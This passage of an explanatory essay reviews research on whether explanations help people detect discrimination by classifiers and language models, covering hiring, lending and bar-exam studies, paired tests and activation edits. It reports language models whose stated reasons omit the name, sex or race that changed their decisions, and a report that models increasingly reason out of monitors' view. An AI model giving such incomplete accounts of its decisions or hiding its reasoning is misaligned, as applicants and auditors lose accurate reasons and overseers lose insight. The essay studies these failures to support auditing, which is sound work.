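People who said they understood how the system reached a decision also tended to call the process fair (a correlation of 0.40). This doesn't prove that understanding made the process seem fairer. If understanding does have that effect, a simple, incomplete explanation like the toy bank's remark about €100,000 could make a discriminatory refusal seem more acceptable.

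### Biased decisions from a real model

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used the same four styles of explanation, but generated them from a real model that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The model's inputs were race, age, the seriousness of the charge, earlier convictions and juvenile convictions. In the test data, 23 predictions would have changed if the defendant's race alone had been different, so these decisions were biased.

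In the experiment, 160 online workers each saw one style of explanation. Half saw a model trained on the original data. The others saw one trained on data altered to reduce racial bias, which changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Each worker judged six defendants, two of them from the group with biased decisions, and rated the software's fairness from 1 to 7.

The workers rated the biased decisions as clearly less fair, and they reacted much more to an unfair decision than to an unfair model. By the usual conversion from the test statistics, the difference between biased and unbiased decisions accounts for roughly 40% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained, while the difference between the two models accounts for only about 3%.

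The gap between biased and unbiased cases was widest for the two local styles, sensitivity and case-based explanations. A sensitivity explanation shows directly that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been white. The influence list describes the whole model by showing the weight on every feature, but readers have to work out for themselves whether race was decisive for this person. The interaction between explanation style and type of case was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), although the direct comparison between the sensitivity and influence styles was significant (p = 0.02).

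Dodge and colleagues suggest using global explanations to evaluate the model and local ones to examine individual cases. Their advice about local explanations has better support. They report no comparison in which a global explanation exposed the model-wide problem better than a local one, and people who already trusted machine learning rated predictions as even fairer when they saw global explanations.

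The larger gap may not come only from people detecting racial bias, because the biased predictions were also very uncertain, with an average confidence of 52%. A case-based explanation might show that barely half of the people with identical records had reoffended. One worker complained about this, which is an objection to weak evidence rather than to racial bias. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can rank the styles but can't show that any of them is better than giving no explanation.

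A true partial explanation could also reassure people about a biased model. One worker who saw sensitivity explanations from the original model wrote that the rationale, no prior offences, was so basic "that it has to be fair". The model was biased, even though that particular prediction may well have been unbiased. The worker was like someone who trusts the college's classifier after reading only April's explanation, which correctly omits her hometown.

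The workers' fairness ratings also depended on their views about using race to predict crime. About a third considered it fair or neutral. Unlike the others, they didn't rate the original model as less fair than the altered one, and an explanation that showed race was decisive didn't bother them. An auditor therefore can't tell from their fairness ratings whether they had noticed the role of race.

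### Noticing a bias without correcting it

Most people object when an explanation admits discrimination. In a hiring experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants saw a decision with an openly discriminatory reason, a reason about the applicant's experience, or no reason. They rated the decision as more unfair when the reason was discriminatory than in the other two cases, and the type of explanation accounted for about a third of the variation in their ratings. But the paper acknowledges that real employers would avoid giving such a reason. The result shows how people react when discrimination is admitted, and it is harder for them to detect discrimination that the provider of an explanation has left out.

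Bias through a proxy is harder to detect from an explanation, because an accurate explanation can leave out the protected feature. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal et al., 2023) compared directly biased models with models biased through a proxy. Participants judged applicants with a model's help, with or without explanations. Some also received disclosures that the model was biased or that the proxy was correlated with the protected feature.

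Explanations helped people notice direct bias, but indirect bias, which works through a proxy, was harder to notice. Disclosures helped with indirect bias, especially alongside explanations. This makes sense, since a reader who sees only the proxy may not know which group it stands for.

Participants who noticed the model's bias did not reliably make fairer decisions. Explanations made participants' decisions follow the model's biases more closely, whether or not they had noticed those biases. When the bias was indirect, disclosures helped participants recognize it and make fairer decisions. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend explanations for exposing direct bias, and explanations with both disclosures for exposing indirect bias. They did not find that combining explanations with disclosures made decisions fairer.

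Participants judged the applicants one at a time and never saw the whole pool, which Goyal and colleagues list as a limitation. A regulator or other professional auditor with thousands of decisions can compare groups, and so might do better than these results suggest. An employee who approves or rejects a model's recommendations one by one is in much the same position as the participants.

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) also measured decisions. Explanations that cited features changed people's views of how fair the system was, and those views were related to how readily they followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. People who follow recommendations less often without being able to tell them apart will reject some correct ones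 along with the incorrect ones.

Researchers who develop explanation methods have started to acknowledge this gap. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines software that flags employees for possible misuse of company data, and proposes several facts that audits of its explanations should report. Angdembay says researchers must still test whether reporting these facts improves anyone's decisions, and cites *Discrimination Exposed?* (Skirzyński, Danks and Ustun, 2025), on how reliable explanations are for detecting discrimination.

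### Longer explanations of a discriminatory model

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested what happens when an explanation contains more true but irrelevant detail. Their model predicts, based only on race and gender, that every Black man who graduates from law school will fail the bar exam and every other graduate will pass.

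The 83 participants each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions, and said whether they thought each candidate would pass. There were three versions of the explanation:

- The basic version gave the candidate's profile, the prediction and some background, including the prestigious university where the model's developers worked.
- The second version added statistics about the model's accuracy.
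- The full version also showed how the candidate compared with others on each feature, and profiles of the three most similar candidates.

Everything in the full version was correct, but some of it was misleading. The model's accuracy of 93.7% sounds high, but it is lower than the 94.8% that predicting a pass for everyone would have achieved. The explanation showed the similar candidates' real exam results, not the model's predictions. This hid the fact that the model predicted failure for all the Black men in the data, because only a fraction of them had failed. The explanation also displayed features such as grades, which encouraged readers to think that the model used them.

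People who saw the full version of the explanation agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89% of the time, compared with 75%. Their trust scores averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 among people who saw the basic version. They were also more satisfied with the explanation.

The results on perceived bias are weaker. On a 7-point scale, people rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 with the basic version and 4.8 with each of the others. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between versions. In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people with the basic version mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. So even in that group, most people did not report a problem with a model that used only race and gender. Three people in the study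 partly identified what the model relied on, and nobody identified it fully.

This is good evidence that irrelevant detail can increase trust in a biased model. But every participant saw the same discriminatory model, so the study doesn't fully test whether people can detect discrimination. A group shown a fair model might have reported problems with race or gender nearly as often.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, also found in a user study that deceptive explanations can mislead people. Their formal analysis suggests that readers need to know the subject to detect some kinds of deception. Most loan applicants know little about how a lender's data relate to default.

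### Coverage and length

None of the three explanations in the bar exam experiment was complete, so the experiment doesn't show that complete explanations mislead people. Correll and colleagues made their explanations longer without covering any more of the model's reasons. The complete reason for each predicted failure is that the candidate is a Black man. That explanation is much shorter than any of the three, and participants would have learned from it what almost none of them worked out.

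Dodge and colleagues cite earlier experiments that did separate the two. Kulesza and colleagues found in 2013 that people understood a system best when its explanations were both highly accurate and highly complete. But more complete explanations are usually longer and more complex, and Narayanan and colleagues found in 2018 that people performed worse with such explanations and liked them less. Neither finding is about discrimination, but together they suggest that an extra line is worth including only if readers need the information in it.

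Few additions to an explanation help someone looking for discrimination. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the useful addition was the link between the proxy and the protected feature. Other background information can be true but make no difference. In a hiring experiment with 716 people, *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) found that explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions did not change people's views.

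Readers' preferences are a poor guide to what an explanation should include. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes an experiment in which people preferred explanations with two causal mechanisms to those with one. An auditor might welcome this preference, since the second reason may be the one that mentions sex. Participants in the bar exam study were also happiest with the version that gave them the most material, but none of that material helped them see the bias.

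None of these experiments compared one sufficient reason with the complete reason for the same decisions. A direct test would show one group one sufficient reason for each decision, a second group the complete reason, and a third group the complete reason with added irrelevant detail. Researchers would then count how often each group flagged the biased decisions and wrongly flagged the unbiased ones.

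Until someone runs such a test, it is probably best to have software search all the reasons and show people only the relevant ones. The software could pick out the shortest reason or the smallest change that includes a protected feature, and put it in the first line of the letter. The toy bank's letter would then open with the fact that the bank would have lent to a man with the same income. Dodge and colleagues' results suggest that many readers would recognise this as unfair but that some would see nothing wrong with it, so applicants' reactions can't be used to decide whether it is unlawful.

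## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

The participants in the bar exam experiment read explanations that researchers had put together. A language model, a program that generates text one word or part of a word at a time, can write its own. It can read a job application, decide whether to interview the applicant and give reasons in fluent prose, which an employer could paste straight into a letter. Automated screening has already reached the courts. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

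### Why the reasons may not match the decision

If the model decides first and explains afterwards, the explanation is new text that need not describe the calculation behind the decision. Many models instead write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This reasoning can affect the answer, because the model generates each word from everything that comes before it. But the applicant's name is still in the input, and it can affect the answer directly or by changing which strengths and weaknesses the model writes about.

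*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer and *unsound* if it cites something that didn't. An unsound explanation is false, whereas one that is only incomplete is partial.

The best-known early evidence that these explanations can be incomplete comes from Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They asked models questions about two people who differ in one trait, such as race, sex or disability, without giving enough information to settle the answer. In one question, two women sit on a conference panel, one who uses a wheelchair and one who has blonde hair, and the model has to say which of them knew her material. The models' answers sometimes followed social stereotypes that their written reasoning never mentioned.

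In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman with slightly different strengths. Asked 100 times, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. The explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but none cited gender in either version.

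Averaged over the two versions, the younger candidate won 52% of the time and the woman won 72% of the time. So the candidates' sex had a large effect on the decisions, but the explanations left it out and were mostly about age, traits and skills, which made almost no difference overall.

### How a paired test works

Matton and colleagues' swap is a small *paired test*, which applies the design of the fictitious-résumé studies to a model. A larger one goes like this:

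1. Collect real or realistic applications.
2. Make two copies of each, identical except for the name and pronouns.
3. Submit each copy separately, with the same instructions.
4. Count the pairs in which the two copies got different decisions, in each direction.
5. Read the reasons the model gave in those pairs.

Suppose an auditor tests 200 applications and gets these results.

| | Man's copy: interview | Man's copy: reject |
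|---|---|---|
| **Woman's copy: interview** | 90 | 22 |
| **Woman's copy: reject** | 8 | 80 |

The model would interview 112 of the women and 98 of the men, a gap of 7 percentage points. This gap comes entirely from the 30 pairs in which the decisions differed, and equals (22 − 8) / 200. If each of those 30 decisions had been equally likely to favor the woman or the man, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur in about 1.6% of such tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

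Suppose the 60 explanations for those 30 pairs all discuss experience and none mentions sex. Experience can't be the whole reason for the decisions, because it is the same within each pair but the decisions differ. The auditor can conclude this without trusting anything the model wrote.

A single pair with different decisions is weaker evidence here than it was with the classifiers discussed earlier, because language models often pick words partly at random, so the same file can get different decisions on different runs. The auditor can switch the randomness off, as Gao and colleagues did, or run each copy many times. Random changes also tend to cancel out over many pairs, so they don't consistently favour one group.

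### Hiring decisions that change with the name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran paired tests with real résumés from information technology. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, some of which explicitly forbade favouring either side. With a simple prompt, the instructions worked and the gaps were small. When the prompt also described a real employer, such as Meta, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. They favoured Black over White candidates and women over men in every model where they appeared. (Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so the direction doesn't excuse the gap.)

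Karvonen and Marks then searched the stated reasons for any mention of race or gender, both by keyword and with a second language model, and found none. Three of the models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had been told to give only one or two sentences of reasoning, which left little room for a full account. But Claude 4 Sonnet wrote at length, and its reasoning didn't mention race or gender for any of the 63 résumés on which its decision changed.

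In one of these pairs, the same résumé was submitted under the names Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). In both cases, the model noted a military and government background and a résumé that could look more polished. It called Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but gave the background and format as reasons to reject Baker. The facts it cited were real, but they can't have guaranteed Baker's rejection, since the model recommended interviewing Williams despite the same facts. Unless the difference was random, every sufficient reason for rejecting him includes his name or pronouns. This pair can't be used to tell whether race or sex made the difference, because both were changed.

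### Searching for biases that models don't mention

An auditor who tests only for race and sex bias will miss any other bias. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. A language model read 30 applications, suggested features that might matter, and wrote versions of each file with and without them. The researchers reported an *unverbalized bias* if the decisions that changed went significantly more often in one direction, and the reasoning cited the feature in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. They tested seven models on 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

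In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names or affiliations, by roughly 3 to 5 points, and their explanations usually omitted this. In lending, five models favoured women by about 1.5 to 3 points. The search also found features that few auditors would have listed. Three models approved more loans for applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two approved more for applicants who wrote formally. Either feature could act as a proxy for national origin.

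In one loan example, which resembles the Williams and Baker pair, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one response and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

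These results probably understate the problem. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method missed 6 of 40 cases. The method also counts a factor as disclosed when the model mentions it only to deny that it matters. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often noted an applicant's likely race and sometimes added that it was irrelevant to lending. An auditor should test whether such denials are true. On the other hand, some of the edited files may have differed in more than the intended feature, and Arcuschin and colleagues stress that an unmentioned influence isn't always improper.

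### What the count can hide

Gao and colleagues sent 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, with Black- and White-sounding names, to each of 14 models. They asked for a "yes" or "no" without reasons. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Yes only for White-sounding name | Yes only for Black-sounding name | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12, favouring White |
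| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01, favouring Black |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 0.67, favouring Black |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14, not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White-sounding names. Every later model either favoured Black-sounding names or showed no significant gap, so an audit of one model is weak evidence about its successor.

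GPT-5.4-mini has the smallest gap of the four models, so it looks the fairest, yet changing the name changed its decision in 1,775 pairs, over three times as many as for Gemma. The changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, as they did at the bank with different rules for men and women. Arcuschin and colleagues' method wouldn't report this either, because it tests for decisions that favour one group overall.

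Some of the 1,775 changes may not be due to race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, a 2026 paper on name-based audits, warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute, and a model might react to class, age or spelling. An auditor could check by also swapping one White-sounding name for another. If that changes just as many decisions, the model is inconsistent across names in general, which is a different problem from racial discrimination. Using many names also helps. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

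Removing names from résumés doesn't stop models from inferring ethnicity or gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés for Singapore. The languages an applicant listed were enough for models to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. A test that changes only the name would miss these proxies. An auditor who adds such details to a résumé may find a disparity without learning how it arises. *PopResume* (2026) also argues that inserting them artificially breaks their natural links with the rest of the applicant's history.

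A model's decision can also depend on the wording of the request, including whether it asks for an explanation. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, asking for reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap, but Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may amplify bias. An auditor therefore needs the provider's exact prompt, including the job description and any instruction about how selective to be, and should ask for reasons only if the provider does.

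### What stated reasons are still good for

There is evidence that the reasons a language model gives for a decision help predict its decisions in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing a second model one decision and asking it to guess the first model's decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the wrong guesses. When the task was to predict people's incomes, explanations were no more likely to mislead if the second case differed in sex or race.

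This conflicts with the hiring results less than it seems to, because qualifications settle most hiring decisions. An explanation that cites only qualifications will predict most of those decisions correctly, even if it omits the name that changes one in twenty. Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five of their predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

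Stated reasons are also specific enough to check. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between short encyclopedia-style profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were about something that the profile did contain. Rastogi then added the supposedly missing fact and asked again. In one of three sets of tests, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did; in the other two it did not. The tests used factual questions, not job applications, but the same method can be used on a rejected application. If an applicant is told that she has no certificate, she can check whether her file contains one, and an auditor can add one and rerun the model.

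Luo and colleagues check for omissions instead. Their software deletes from the file everything that the explanation didn't cite as a reason, then asks the model again. If the answer changes, something the explanation left out probably influenced the first answer. They then give the applicant the second answer, so that the decision fits the explanation. On Turpin and colleagues' questions, this reduced the number of hidden influences on one model from 12 to 6. It didn't reduce the number for a smaller model, whose explanations cited different facts on each run. The method also wouldn't remove a proxy that the explanation cites, such as a college.

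Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. Screening a résumé probably takes far less reasoning, so an auditor can infer very little from a chain of thought that never mentions the applicant's sex. Outsiders may not see the chain of thought at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI shows users only summaries of it, and that some Anthropic models leave it out by default.

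### Reading and altering the model's internal activity

With access to the model itself, an auditor can examine what happens between the application and the answer. At each stage of processing, the model represents the text as long lists of numbers, its *activations*. Karvonen and Marks took texts that differed in the person's race, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction in which the activations vary with race. They found one for gender in the same way. Their software then adjusts the activations while the model reads an application:

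v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the race direction (scaled to length one), v·u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If White-coded texts average 3 and Black-coded texts average −1, the software sets every application's position along u to 1 and leaves the components of v at right angles to u unchanged.

In four open models, this cut gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Gemma-3 12B went from accepting 53.5% of candidates to 67%, more than closing the gaps alone would seem to require, so the edit probably affected other things too.

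The method can also provide evidence about proxies. Karvonen and Marks added a college alumni group to anonymised résumés, and the models favoured résumés that listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those that listed Georgetown or Emory. Adjusting the race direction, which they had derived from unrelated texts, removed most of the gap. This suggests that the models treated the college as a sign of race. A paired test of colleges can't establish this by itself, because the gap could also reflect the colleges' reputations.

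Other internal methods try to list what a model represents. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers then try to name. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used one to change only a model's internal representation of a patient's race. The model's written reasoning didn't mention race as a factor in the resulting assessments. Ahsan and Wallace think such features may show whether a model relies on race better than its written reasoning does, though adjusting them did less to reduce bias in realistic clinical tasks.

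These lists can also have gaps. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, altering the activations showed that demographic information affected the outcome, but sparse autoencoders found no feature for race. The information may have been spread across many features. Conversely, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals which influence hiring differed between demographic groups, although hiring rates did not differ significantly. An auditor who saw only the signals might report discrimination that had not yet affected any decision.

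The features in an internal explanation can depend on the analyst's choices. Angdembay found that changing the comparison group of workers replaced many of the features used to explain a flag. The five features selected originally were active on only 14 of the 73 days of simulated misuse held back for testing, and those 14 days came from just two people.

These methods can show that a representation of race affects a model's decisions, and roughly by how much, but they don't produce a complete reason, which would list the combinations of facts that guarantee a particular rejection. They also require the model's weights, which providers of commercial models rarely release, whereas a paired test requires only permission to submit applications.
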